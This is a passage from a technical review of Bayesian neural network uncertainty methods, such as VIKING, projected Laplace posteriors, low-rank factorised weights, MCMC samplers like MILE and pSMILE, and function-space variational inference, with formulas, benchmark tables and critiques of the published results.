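Roy and colleagues measure the distance between two nearby weight settings by how much the training predictions differ:

$$d^2(w, w+\delta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \|f_{w+\delta}(x_n) - f_w(x_n)\|^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta.$$

Two weight settings are at distance zero if a smooth path connects them without changing any training prediction. The matrix $J^\top J$ still changes along such a path, so a Gaussian built from it depends on where on the path training stopped. For example, suppose we fit one ReLU unit to one observation at $x=1$, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1 on each weight. If the incoming and output weights are both 1, the linearised predictive variance at $x=1$ is 0.67. If they are 10 and 0.1, the function is identical but the variance is 0.99.

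Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, replaces one large Gaussian step with many small ones:

1. Start at the trained weights and compute $J$.
2. Draw a small random step outside the Fisher kernel space, shorter in directions where the predictions change quickly.
3. Move, recompute $J$ at the new weights, and repeat.

The samples can therefore follow the valley as it curves. The linearised Laplace approximation corresponds to taking a single step, which helps explain why linearising improves the Laplace method even though it adds an approximation. The following results are for a 270,000-weight network on CIFAR-10.

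| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | House-number detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, real network | 0.717 | 0.997 | 0.599 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 0.863 | 0.614 | 0.854 |
| Laplace diffusion | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.862 |

AUROC is the chance that the method assigns more uncertainty to a random unfamiliar image than to a random familiar one. At least one published likelihood is a misprint. For clothing pictures, the paper reports a negative log-likelihood of 0.001 for diffusion at 90.6% accuracy, but the misclassified images alone must contribute at least 0.065.

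The tested diffusion has a drawback that is hardly visible in these scores. It takes no steps inside the kernel, so it also leaves out directions that are flat on the training data but not elsewhere. For the quadratic fitted at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the exact predictive variance at $x=3$ is 32.2, of which directions outside the kernel contribute only 0.17.

### Sampling only inside the kernel

Miani and colleagues do the reverse. Their projected posterior is a Gaussian centred on a trained network, with the prior's variance inside the kernel and none outside:

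$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\; \tau^2\, U U^\top\big),$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the kernel. The evidence for this approximation has its maximum at a prior variance $\tau^2$ equal to the squared length of the trained weights divided by the rank of $J$. (The paper prints this expression as the formula for the precision, which inverts it.)

The difficulty is the projection. Projecting directly means inverting a matrix with one row for every output of every training example, or 500,000 rows for CIFAR-10. But a direction is in the kernel of the whole dataset only if it is in the kernel of every batch, which allows a method called alternating projections:

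1. Draw a random vector from the prior.
2. For the first batch, subtract the part of the vector that would change that batch's predictions. This only needs the inverse of a small matrix.
3. Do the same for each later batch in turn.
4. Repeat the whole pass, because each correction partly undoes the earlier ones.

Each pass shrinks the error by at least a constant factor, though progress is slow if different batches have similar gradients. One pass takes about as much compute as one epoch of training.

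The clearest test of the covariances used a network of 4 million weights trained on photographs of celebrities, with some kinds of face held out. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the held-out faces, averaged over three seeds for the Laplace and projected methods.

| Held-out faces | Linearised Laplace, diagonal | Linearised Laplace, low-memory | Projected posterior | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
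| Bald | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Moustache | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The first two columns use the same kind of approximation and differ mainly in whether it keeps covariances. Detection is near chance without covariances, and the Laplace and projected versions perform almost equally well when they include them.

On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the projected posterior has the same accuracy and log-likelihood as the trained network alone, 0.894 and $-0.422$. It avoids the excess variance near the data but doesn't improve the predicted probabilities. Another version reduces computation by preserving only each image's loss, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of outputs. It scaled to a vision transformer with 28 million weights, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell to 0.855 and its log-likelihood to $-2.643$.

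Zero variance at the training inputs is correct only if the observations have no noise. For noisy data such as electricity demand, the exact posterior has positive variance there. Miani and colleagues prove that linearised Laplace also has positive variance at the training inputs, and they count this as underfitting. They limit their method to low-noise problems such as image classification.

### One variance inside the kernel and one outside

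VIKING keeps both parts. The method of Fadel and colleagues, described in *VIKING*, fits a Gaussian with covariance

$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\, U U^\top + \sigma_{\text{im}}^2\, (I - U U^\top).$$

This Gaussian has one mean per weight and only two variances for the entire network, so the million-weight layer described above needs 1,000,002 numbers. The covariance still links weights in all layers because the kernel depends on the whole network.

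If the kernel has dimension $R$ and the prior variance is $\tau^2$, the KL divergence from the prior is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{R\,\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 + (P-R)\,\sigma_{\text{im}}^2 + \|\mu\|^2}{\tau^2} - P + P\log\tau^2 - R\log\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2 - (P-R)\log\sigma_{\text{im}}^2\Big].$$

For a fixed prior and kernel, the best value of $\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$ in a linearised network is the prior variance $\tau^2$, because the data do not constrain those directions. VIKING therefore sets the two equal and learns them together. With $\rho = \sigma_{\text{im}}^2/\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2$, the divergence simplifies to

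$$\tfrac12\Big[(P-R)(\rho - 1 - \log\rho) + \|\mu\|^2/\sigma_{\text{ker}}^2\Big].$$

The variance inside the kernel no longer adds a penalty for each of the kernel's $R$ directions. In a mean-field fit, those directions make the penalty for the correct predictive variance so large.

In a linear model, the best $\sigma_{\text{im}}^2$ is the reciprocal of the average posterior precision outside the kernel. For the quadratic, those precisions are 201 and 401, so the best value is $1/301$. The table compares the predictive variances of all the methods.

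| Input | Exact | Independent fit | Outside the kernel only | Inside the kernel only | Two variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ (training point) | 0.0100 | 0.0149 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| $x=0$ (gap) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $x=3$ | 32.2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 32.0 | 32.2 |

Two variances are enough here because the precisions 201 and 401 are similar. Precisions in a deep network usually differ far more. If 10 directions have a precision of 10,000 and 90 have a precision of 2, the average is about 1,000, so the fitted variance is ten times too large in the first group and 500 times too small in the second. An independent Gaussian makes the same kind of compromise, but here it only affects directions outside the kernel.

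### Fitting VIKING

To draw a sample, VIKING splits a random vector $\varepsilon$ into its kernel part and the rest, as in the earlier test of steps inside and outside the kernel:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ker}} = \varepsilon - J^\top\lambda, \qquad (JJ^\top)\lambda = J\varepsilon.$$

Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear equations, finds $\lambda$ using only products of $J$ and $J^\top$ with vectors, so it never has to store $J$. The image experiments use the smaller $J$ described earlier, with one row per image, and run ten iterations per solve. Rounding errors can spoil the separation between the two parts, so VIKING makes the search directions perpendicular again at each iteration.

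Even one pass through the data per gradient step would be far too slow, and every step moves $\mu$ and therefore changes the kernel. VIKING's answer is a stochastic version of alternating projections. One training step works as follows:

1. Mix the previous kernel sample with fresh noise $\eta$, as $v = \sqrt{\gamma}\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}} + \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\eta$.
2. Project $v$ onto the kernel of the current minibatch to get $\varepsilon_{\text{ker}}$.
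3. Form the part outside the kernel, $\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$, and set $w = \mu + \sigma_{\text{ker}}\varepsilon_{\text{ker}} + \sigma_{\text{im}}\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$.
4. Estimate $R$ by the inner product of the noise with its projection, compute the ELBO, and update $\mu$ and the two variances.

With $\gamma = 1$, the sample receives no fresh noise within an epoch, and with $\gamma = 0$, it is constrained only by the current minibatch. On images of clothing, $\gamma = 1$ quickly gave the highest training accuracy but generalised worse. The main experiments used values of $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.8.

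Anyone implementing this should check step 3, where the published pseudocode computes $\varepsilon_{\text{im}}$ as the difference between the kernel sample at the start of the epoch and the current one. With $\gamma = 0.5$, those two vectors are almost unrelated after ten steps, so their difference is mostly new noise inside the kernel. Samples computed this way don't have the covariance the method specifies.

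Training starts with 20 or 50 epochs of ordinary maximum likelihood, followed by five epochs that adjust only the two variances. This saves compute, but a network that has already fully converged can get stuck when training switches to the ELBO. Tuning only the variances of an already trained network also works, though less well than continuing to train the means.

### VIKING against IVON

*VIKING* compares the two methods on five image datasets, with three runs each. The networks have 44,426 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 272,378 for SVHN (images of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and 21.8 million for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

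| Dataset | Accuracy, VIKING / IVON | Negative log-likelihood, VIKING / IVON | Calibration error, VIKING / IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 / 0.989 | 0.055 / 0.043 | 0.096 / 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.900 / 0.897 | 0.332 / 0.335 | 0.075 / 0.073 |
| SVHN | 0.960 / 0.943 | 0.177 / 0.302 | 0.028 / 0.082 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.877 / 0.835 | 0.407 / 0.817 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| Imagenette | 0.887 / 0.876 | 0.403 / 0.656 | 0.077 / 0.069 |

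VIKING also did better at most detection tasks. With a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC for detecting digits was 0.898, against 0.801 for IVON. For CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.805 against 0.714. IVON was slightly better at telling handwritten letters from digits, with 0.918 against 0.913.

The large CIFAR-10 gap is probably not all due to the covariance. The IVON baseline is weak here, since Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% with IVON on a network of the same design, nine points higher. The two methods also ran at different temperatures. VIKING multiplied its KL term by $10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-10, a value chosen by a search. That is a temperature of 0.05 if the loss averages over the 50,000 images, and far lower if the loss is a sum. IVON's effective sample size equalled the number of training images, which is a temperature of 1, and its search did not vary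 this setting. IVON was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.763 at an accuracy of 0.835, and a lower temperature may well reduce this. Running IVON at a lower temperature would show how much of the gap remains.

The paper's formula for expected calibration error must differ from the usual one. On MNIST, VIKING's accuracy is 0.991 and its average confidence is 0.992, so the usual error cannot exceed about 0.017, yet the paper reports 0.096. The paper's figures for SWAG, last-layer Laplace and the method of Miani and colleagues come from the earlier paper, which trained different networks, so I would leave them out of any comparison.

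*VIKING* also reports that IVON tends to learn nearly the same variance for every weight, and takes this as a sign of an inaccurate posterior. Slow averaging of the curvature could also make the variances similar. IVON's CIFAR-10 run started from a curvature of 1 and took about 310,000 steps. At the averaging rate that Shen and colleagues recommend, about 4% of that starting value would remain at the end, which could hide smaller differences between weights. Equal variances are also not necessarily inaccurate, since the near-exact sampler gave most weights almost the prior's standard deviation. VIKING itself uses only two variances, and its contribution is to choose the directions in which they apply.

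VIKING's projection needs a backward pass for every conjugate-gradient iteration of each sample, so ten iterations mean roughly ten times the gradient work of ordinary training. IVON with one sample takes only about 20% more time than ordinary training, but it used five samples per step in these tests, which narrows the difference. Three runs on small networks are enough to show that a posterior with two variances can compete with one that has hundreds of thousands, but not how VIKING behaves at the scale of the GPT-2 experiments. Neither method had an extensive search over settings on the largest network.

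### Correlations from a product of thin matrices

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Toure and Stephens, restructures the weights instead of the covariance. It writes the layer's weight matrix as the product $W = AB^\top$ described earlier, where $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $n \times r$, and places independent Gaussians on the entries of both factors. At rank 10, this takes 40,000 numbers for the example layer. The product is the whole weight matrix, whereas a low-rank adapter in a language model adds its product to existing weights.

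The distribution over $W$ is "singular" in the sense that all its probability lies on matrices of rank at most $r$, a set with zero volume among all $m \times n$ matrices, so it has no density. Singular learning theory uses the word in a different sense.

Two weights in the same row share entries of $A$, so their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{ij'}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathrm{Var}(A_{ik})\,\mathbb{E}[B_{jk}]\,\mathbb{E}[B_{j'k}], \qquad j \ne j'.$$

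The formula for weights in the same column swaps the roles of $A$ and $B$. Weights that share neither a row nor a column have zero covariance, as in the earlier product of two matrices. Each weight in the example layer can therefore correlate with at most 1,998 of the other 999,999. These correlations follow the rows and columns of the matrix, which need not match the directions that the data do not constrain.

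The paper also proves that cutting a trained matrix down to rank $r$ changes the expected loss by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\sum_{i>r} s_i^2}$, where the $s_i$ are the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components). A low rank therefore changes the loss little if those values fall quickly, which anyone with a trained network can check. A second bound limits the gap between training and test error. Using a low rank multiplies its complexity term by $\sqrt{r(1/m + 1/n)}$, or 0.14 for the example layer, assuming that the largest KL divergence of any single parameter is the same in both models. For the paper's air-quality network, the bound is informative only up to rank 11, but the experiments used ranks 14 and 20.

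The experiments covered deaths in intensive care, air pollution in Beijing, and film reviews. The unfamiliar data came from newborn patients, another city, and news articles, respectively.

| Measure | Low-rank | Independent Gaussians | Five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: negative log-likelihood | 0.433 | 0.401 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care: detecting newborns (AUROC) | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.738 |
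| Air quality: mean absolute error | 10.63 | 10.55 | 10.45 |
| Air quality: detecting another city (AUROC) | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.730 |
| Reviews: accuracy | 0.806 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| Reviews: negative log-likelihood | 0.527 | 0.552 | 0.434 |
| Reviews: detecting news (AUROC) | 0.640 | 0.622 | 0.657 |
| Reviews: parameters | 1.5 million | 19.8 million | 49.6 million |

The strongest result is in detecting data from another city, where the independent fit does no better than chance. The gain on newborns is smaller than the independent fit's standard deviation across five runs, 0.051. On the reviews, total training time fell from 23.1 to 8.2 minutes. In a controlled measurement, peak memory halved, but the time per epoch fell only from 6.45 to 5.88 seconds. According to conference slides for *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, combining five low-rank models cut the calibration error on the reviews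 from 0.166 to 0.054.

These results don't isolate the effect of the correlations, because a low-rank network is a different model with far fewer parameters and may generalise better for that reason alone. Comparing the fit with a reference posterior for the low-rank model would show whether the fitted variance is right.

### The factors are non-identifiable too

There is an obvious objection to putting independent Gaussians on $A$ and $B$. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

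$$(AG)(BG^{-\top})^\top = AGG^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top,$$

so the data cannot distinguish $(A, B)$ from $(AG, BG^{-\top})$. The factors have $r^2$ redundant directions, and an independent Gaussian over them faces the same problem that the method was supposed to reduce.

The objection is correct, but it matters little for a large layer. At rank 10, there are 100 redundant directions among the factors' 20,000 entries. Under the earlier rule of $\frac12\log N$ for each direction that a fit narrows unnecessarily, these directions add about 460 nats to the penalty at $N = 10{,}000$. The total for all the entries is about 92,000 nats if the data constrain everything else. In return, the factorization removes 980,100 of the layer's million dimensions. The trade-off is worse in small layers or at high rank. For example, the air-quality network has a $15 \times 256$ matrix at rank 14. Its factors have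 3,794 entries, only 46 fewer than the full matrix, and 196 redundant directions.

A Gaussian prior with equal variances breaks some of this redundancy, but it leaves the rotations, which account for 45 of the 100 redundant directions at rank 10. The paper's prior, a mixture of two Gaussians for each entry, varies with direction, so it also breaks the rotations. It still allows reordering the ten columns and flipping their signs, which gives $2^{10} \times 10!$, or 3.7 billion, equivalent copies. Fixing a $10 \times 10$ block of $B$ at the identity would remove all the redundancy, but the prior would then treat some rows differently from others.

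The network's symmetries also remain, so the posterior is still degenerate even though the factorisation makes the weight space smaller. Rescaling a ReLU unit, which multiplies a row of one layer's factor and divides a row of the next layer's, still leaves the network's function unchanged, as does swapping hidden units.

### Matching the option to the failure

The tests in the previous section separate errors that call for different remedies.

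| What the tests show | First option to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong widths, up to a few thousand weights | Full covariance | Curved valleys |
| Errors mainly from correlated inputs to a layer | Kronecker covariance | Links between layers |
| Too little variance in gaps, accurate network, little noise | Projected posterior | Zero variance at training inputs |
| Too wide near the data and too narrow in gaps | VIKING, with the KL weight reported | About ten times the gradient work |
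| Full-sized kernel steps spoil the training predictions | Linearised predictions | Behaviour far from the trained weights |
| Too many parameters, fast-falling singular values | $W = AB^\top$ | A different model, redundant factors |

I would try linearised predictions before Laplace diffusion, because they keep the kernel variance that the tested version of the diffusion drops. Wei and Lau's learned change of coordinates can also follow a curved valley, but nobody has scaled it to deep networks.

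For a network too large for any of these methods, IVON at a temperature chosen on held-out data is still a reasonable way to predict well on familiar inputs, provided nobody relies on its variance for unfamiliar ones. If the fit has settled between permuted copies of a solution, a richer covariance may not help because the Gaussian still has only one centre, but a symmetrised posterior addresses this problem directly.

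## Using ensembles, sampling or distributions over functions

Even a Gaussian that follows the flat directions, such as VIKING's, has only one centre and cannot follow a curved valley of low loss. Ensembles and samplers replace the single Gaussian. Function-space methods usually keep it but measure its distance from the prior by the functions it produces. Another approach uses less compute by placing a distribution over only a few of the weights, which is often the only feasible choice for a language model.

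### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting weights, averages the predictions, and uses their spread as the predictive variance. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the storage of a single network and M times the compute for training and prediction, although the runs can go in parallel.

Ensemble members can order their units differently without harm, because the ensemble averages their outputs, not their weights. Rügamer points out that an ensemble can even have the same form as the limiting posterior if the network has exactly the right number of units, the data are unlimited and every training run reaches the best weights. Each member is then a permuted copy of one solution.

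If the network has surplus units, the ensemble includes only a few of the continuously many ways to split a unit, but this doesn't affect its predictions. Dead units matter more. The earlier unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(-10-x)$ is off at every recorded temperature, but with a unit-variance prior on its output weight, it adds a standard deviation of 10 to the prediction at $-20$ degrees. The ensemble lacks this uncertainty because weight decay shrinks that output weight to zero in every member.

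For the quadratic fitted at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, the ensemble's predictive variance depends heavily on how its members are trained. With weight decay, all members converge to the same best set of coefficients. Without weight decay, gradient descent never moves along the kernel direction, so each member keeps its initial value in that direction. The table compares the predictive variances when the initial weights are drawn from the prior.

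| Input | Exact posterior | Ensemble with weight decay | Ensemble without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ (training point) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ (gap) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $x=3$ | 32.2 | 0 | 32.0 |

In linear regression, each ensemble member is an exact posterior sample if we add fresh noise to its targets and decay its weights towards its own draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In a neural network, the members differ even with weight decay because training finds different solutions, but their spread depends on the initialisation and the optimiser as well as the data.

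### Sampling from trained networks

Markov chain samplers need no Gaussian assumption, but chains that start at random weights often get stuck. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) found that many did so almost immediately, especially with ReLU units, and predicted worse than a linear model. They therefore trained an ensemble first, started one No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) chain from each member, and pooled the draws from all chains.

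On six regression datasets, this method usually improved on the ensemble, even with few samples. For aerofoil noise, the average test log-likelihood was 0.19 for the ensemble, 0.50 with ten samples and 0.58 with 1,000. The method was sometimes unstable. For concrete strength, its average error with 100 samples was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across data splits, compared with an average of 0.32 for the ensemble. With 1,000 samples, its average error was 0.31.

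Staying in one ordering of the hidden units does not make a chain's predictions worse, as with any other fit. The chain must still explore the whole region of weight space with that ordering, which may contain several peaks that correspond to different functions.

The low switching rates in Rügamer's experiments are better evidence that chains keep the same ordering of units than Rügamer's argument that they must. The argument is that a chain with small, smooth steps cannot change its ordering, because two units would have to become identical on the way. This is true only if a single number describes each unit. A unit with one incoming and one output weight is a point in a plane, and two points in a plane can change places without meeting.

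Twelve chains were enough for good results in the 2024 experiments, despite the huge number of permuted copies. Chains stayed on separate peaks in the first layer but moved much more freely in the deeper hidden layers, so Sommer and colleagues suggest that only the few distinct peaks of the early layers need separate chains. They also recommend checking each chain separately by splitting it into four parts and comparing them, because chains on different peaks should disagree.

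However, a chain stuck in one small region passes that check. It is still useful to compare the chains' predictions in gaps between the data. If they disagree there, the weight given to each region is arbitrary, because pooling counts every chain equally regardless of how much posterior probability its region holds.

### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

NUTS takes a long and unpredictable number of steps. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced it with a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed:

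$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\Big(\tfrac{1}{P-1}\nabla \log p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dt + \eta\, dB\Big).$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector in the current direction of motion, $P$ is the number of weights and $dB$ is random noise of strength $\eta$. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the parts of the gradient and the noise that lie along $u$, so they can change the direction of motion but not its speed. The full method, called MILE, works as follows.

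1. Train several networks from different random weights.
2. From each one, take 40,000 steps to settle the chain and tune the step size, then 10,000 more to tune $\eta$.
3. Take another 10,000 steps and keep every tenth or every hundredth.
4. Average the predictions over all the kept weights.

A MILE chain runs for a fixed number of steps, each needing two gradients on the full dataset, so it always takes 120,000 gradient evaluations. NUTS took about 1.1 million in the scaling tests. MILE also skips the accept-or-reject step that makes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo exact, and keeps the resulting error small by limiting how much the simulated energy drifts.

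The next results are for ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. Times are minutes of sampling and exclude the time to train the ensemble.

| Dataset | Log-likelihood: ensemble | NUTS chains | MILE | Time: NUTS | Time: MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bike sharing | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
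| Protein | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Sampling clearly improves on the ensemble on these small problems, but the gains shrink on larger networks. For a convolutional network with 61,706 weights on clothing images, the log-likelihood was $-0.227$ for the ensemble and $-0.216$ for MILE. A single sampled chain averaged $-0.225$, about as good as the full ensemble. On one film-review network with 68,448 weights, MILE and the ensemble tied at $-0.544$.

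All these scores come from ordinary held-out data, so they provide little evidence about how the samplers behave in gaps in the training data. The 2024 paper lists detecting unfamiliar inputs as an open question for samplers of this kind.

### Sampling with minibatches

In the MILE experiments, sampling time grew roughly with the square of the number of observations, so full-dataset gradients are impractical for large problems. Minibatch gradients take less computation but add noise, which is stronger for some weights than for others. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, prove that noise of equal strength in all directions would leave the sampler's target distribution unchanged in continuous time, whereas uneven noise shifts it.

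The pSMILE sampler rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. It also undoes any step whose energy error exceeds the 98th percentile of recent errors. Without this safeguard, sampling failed on large networks.

The rescaling reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated gradient noise, the squared bias was 0.502 without rescaling and 0.055 with it, compared with 0.0001 for the full-batch sampler. For a Gaussian with mean zero, 0.055 corresponds to an error of about a third in the estimated variance. This error matters to anyone who needs the posterior's width as well as better average predictions.

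The rescaled sampler came close to MILE on regression problems when both made the same number of passes through the data. On the energy dataset, its log-likelihood was 2.02 against MILE's 2.20, a difference of several standard deviations, although Sommer and colleagues say that it closed the gap entirely. The larger tests used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million on Imagenette.

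| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy (%) | Log-likelihood | Transformer: accuracy (%) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | −0.303 | 76.88 | −0.986 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 91.40 | −0.258 | 76.38 | −0.782 |
| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.04 | −0.291 | 75.78 | −0.784 |
| pSMILE | 91.35 | −0.260 | 77.32 | −0.771 |

Cyclical sampling, an older method that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size, performs slightly better than pSMILE on the ResNet but worse on the transformer. pSMILE's practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, it improved on the ensemble with initial step sizes spanning four orders of magnitude, while Hamiltonian sampling failed badly when the step size was wrong.

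### A penalty on functions instead of weights

Function-space variational inference keeps the expected log-likelihood but replaces the KL divergence between distributions over weights with the KL divergence between the distributions over functions that they produce. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the function-space divergence is never larger than the weight-space divergence if the prior and the posterior use the same network. Turning weights into functions can only discard information, so it cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The two divergences are equal if every weight setting gives a different function.

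In the example of 1,024 duplicate weights, narrowing every weight's posterior enough to predict correctly adds 1,856 nats to the KL divergence over weights but only 1.8 nats to the KL divergence over functions. The difference equals the invariance gap. When the penalty is the KL divergence over functions, the best independent Gaussian therefore has the exact predictive variance.

Wide networks benefit in the same way. In the linear network with a million hidden units, a slope of 1 added at least 1,000 nats to the penalty on weights. But at any large width, the KL divergence between the correct distribution of the slope and its prior is only about 3.5 nats.

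The new penalty does nothing about directions that are flat only on the training data. In the quadratic example, different values of the three coefficients always give different curves, so the two objectives are identical. The independent fit therefore still has a variance of 0.45 at $x=3$ instead of 32.2. Odgers and colleagues leave function-space methods out of their analysis of linear regression for this reason.

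### When the function-space KL is infinite

Practitioners want function-space methods mainly because a prior on functions can express knowledge such as smoothness or a yearly cycle, usually through a Gaussian process. Burt and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between a network and an ordinary Gaussian process is infinite. This is because a network with finitely many weights can vary in only finitely many directions, while the Gaussian process varies in infinitely many and gives zero probability to the set of functions the network can produce.

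If the prior has variance 1 in one direction and the posterior has variance $10^{-4}$, the KL divergence in that direction is 4.1 nats. It rises to 8.7 nats when the posterior variance is $10^{-8}$ and is infinite when the variance is zero. The divergence is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths. It therefore cannot measure how well networks approximate Gaussian processes, and an infinite value does not mean that they do so badly.

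*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) guarantees a finite divergence by deriving the prior over functions from a prior over the same network's weights. The drawback is that users can no longer choose a Gaussian process as the prior.

*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process and changes the divergence. It treats the network as linear in its weights around their current means, so the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

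1. Compute the expected log-likelihood of a minibatch.
2. Draw $L$ measurement points from the region where predictions matter.
3. Compute the means $m_q, m_p$ and covariance matrices $C_q, C_p$ of the outputs at those points, under the network and under the Gaussian process.
4. Add $\gamma L$ to the diagonal of both matrices, giving $\tilde C_q$ and $\tilde C_p$.
5. Subtract the penalty below from the log-likelihood and take a gradient step.

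$$\tfrac12\Big[(m_q-m_p)^\top \tilde C_p^{-1}(m_q-m_p) + \mathrm{tr}\big(\tilde C_p^{-1}\tilde C_q\big) - L - \log\det\big(\tilde C_p^{-1}\tilde C_q\big)\Big]$$

The added term acts like a small amount of noise in both distributions, so neither has exactly zero variance in any direction. With 100 points and $\gamma = 10^{-10}$, the value used in the experiments, a direction in which the network cannot vary adds about 8.7 nats to the divergence if the prior variance in that direction is 1. A larger $\gamma$ weakens the prior's influence. The objective is no longer guaranteed to lie below the log evidence, so it is a poor basis for comparing models.

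### Evidence for function-space objectives

Cinquin and Bamler's comparisons are unusually relevant because every Bayesian network in them has the same architecture and an independent Gaussian for each weight. The table gives test log-likelihoods on five of the 11 regression datasets.

| Dataset | KL over weights | KL over functions, network prior | Regularised KL, Gaussian process prior |
|---|---|---|---|
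| Energy | −0.93 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Naval | 1.03 | 2.76 | 3.64 |
| Yacht | −1.64 | −1.19 | 1.06 |
| Wine | −1.25 | −2.14 | −1.29 |
| Wave | 6.88 | 5.15 | 5.52 |

Changing the KL term while keeping a prior on weights raised the average score on eight of the 11 datasets, and the Gaussian process version beat the ordinary fit on nine. Much of the weakness of mean-field fits on such data therefore comes from the objective. The methods also differ in their priors and in where they linearise the network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of equivalent weights.

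The Gaussian process version also detected unfamiliar inputs better than the ordinary mean-field fit on ten of the 11 datasets. For images, the result depended heavily on the measurement points. With the function-space fit, a network trained on clothing pictures classified inputs as familiar or unfamiliar with 99.7% accuracy when the points were images of Japanese characters and 85.3% when they were random noise, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary fit. For a network trained on digits, the function-space fit with random points was slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 92.1% against 92.8%. Accuracy will probably fall short of 99.7% when the user doesn't know what unfamiliar images might look like.

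For an already trained network, the *laplax* (2025) software library describes FSP-Laplace, which combines a linearised Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior. FSP-Laplace first retrains the network under that prior, so it is more than a step added after ordinary training. If the Gaussian process describes the data well, using it without a network may work even better. In a test on ocean currents with 20 velocity measurements, an exact Gaussian process had a log-likelihood of $-0.5$, against $-6.6$ for Cinquin and Bamler's method.

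### Uncertainty in only some of the weights

If the hidden layers are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the exact linear regression posterior applies to the output weights, and the electricity network would need only a $51 \times 51$ covariance matrix. The permutation and rescaling symmetries disappear because the hidden units no longer vary. Duplicate units remain, but a full covariance matrix captures the resulting correlations between their output weights exactly.

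This approach misses uncertainty about the hidden units themselves. The network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)$, with outputs of 0 at $x=-1$ and 1 at $x=1$, had a standard deviation of 0.25 at $x=0$ when the kink $c$ could move. If training fixes the kink at $-1$, the data determine $a$, leaving no uncertainty between the two points. A larger network does better if some of its trained units bend inside this gap, but the training objective does little to put them there.

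A Gaussian over the last layer also makes the distribution of $f_w(x)$ Gaussian at every input, so it can never have two peaks. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) proves that randomness earlier in the network removes this limit. A sufficiently large network can approximate any continuous distribution of the outcome given the input, with a few random offsets before the final layer and all other parameters fixed. The distribution of those offsets doesn't need to be learned. The paper adds that a finite-width layer whose weights are all random can destroy information about the input, so keeping some units deterministic may help.

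The theorem covers the outcome's total distribution, which combines observation noise with epistemic uncertainty. Like the constructions for two hidden layers, it proves that a suitable setting exists but doesn't show whether the ELBO or any other training method finds it.

### Adapters for language models

LoRA adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and most Bayesian versions put the posterior on $A$ and $B$. According to Cong and colleagues, Laplace-LoRA trains the adapter as usual, then estimates the curvature around the result, but its predictions require the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the adapter weights. In their comparison, neither Laplace-LoRA nor BLoB, the adapter version of Bayes by Backprop, improves accuracy much over ordinary fine-tuning.

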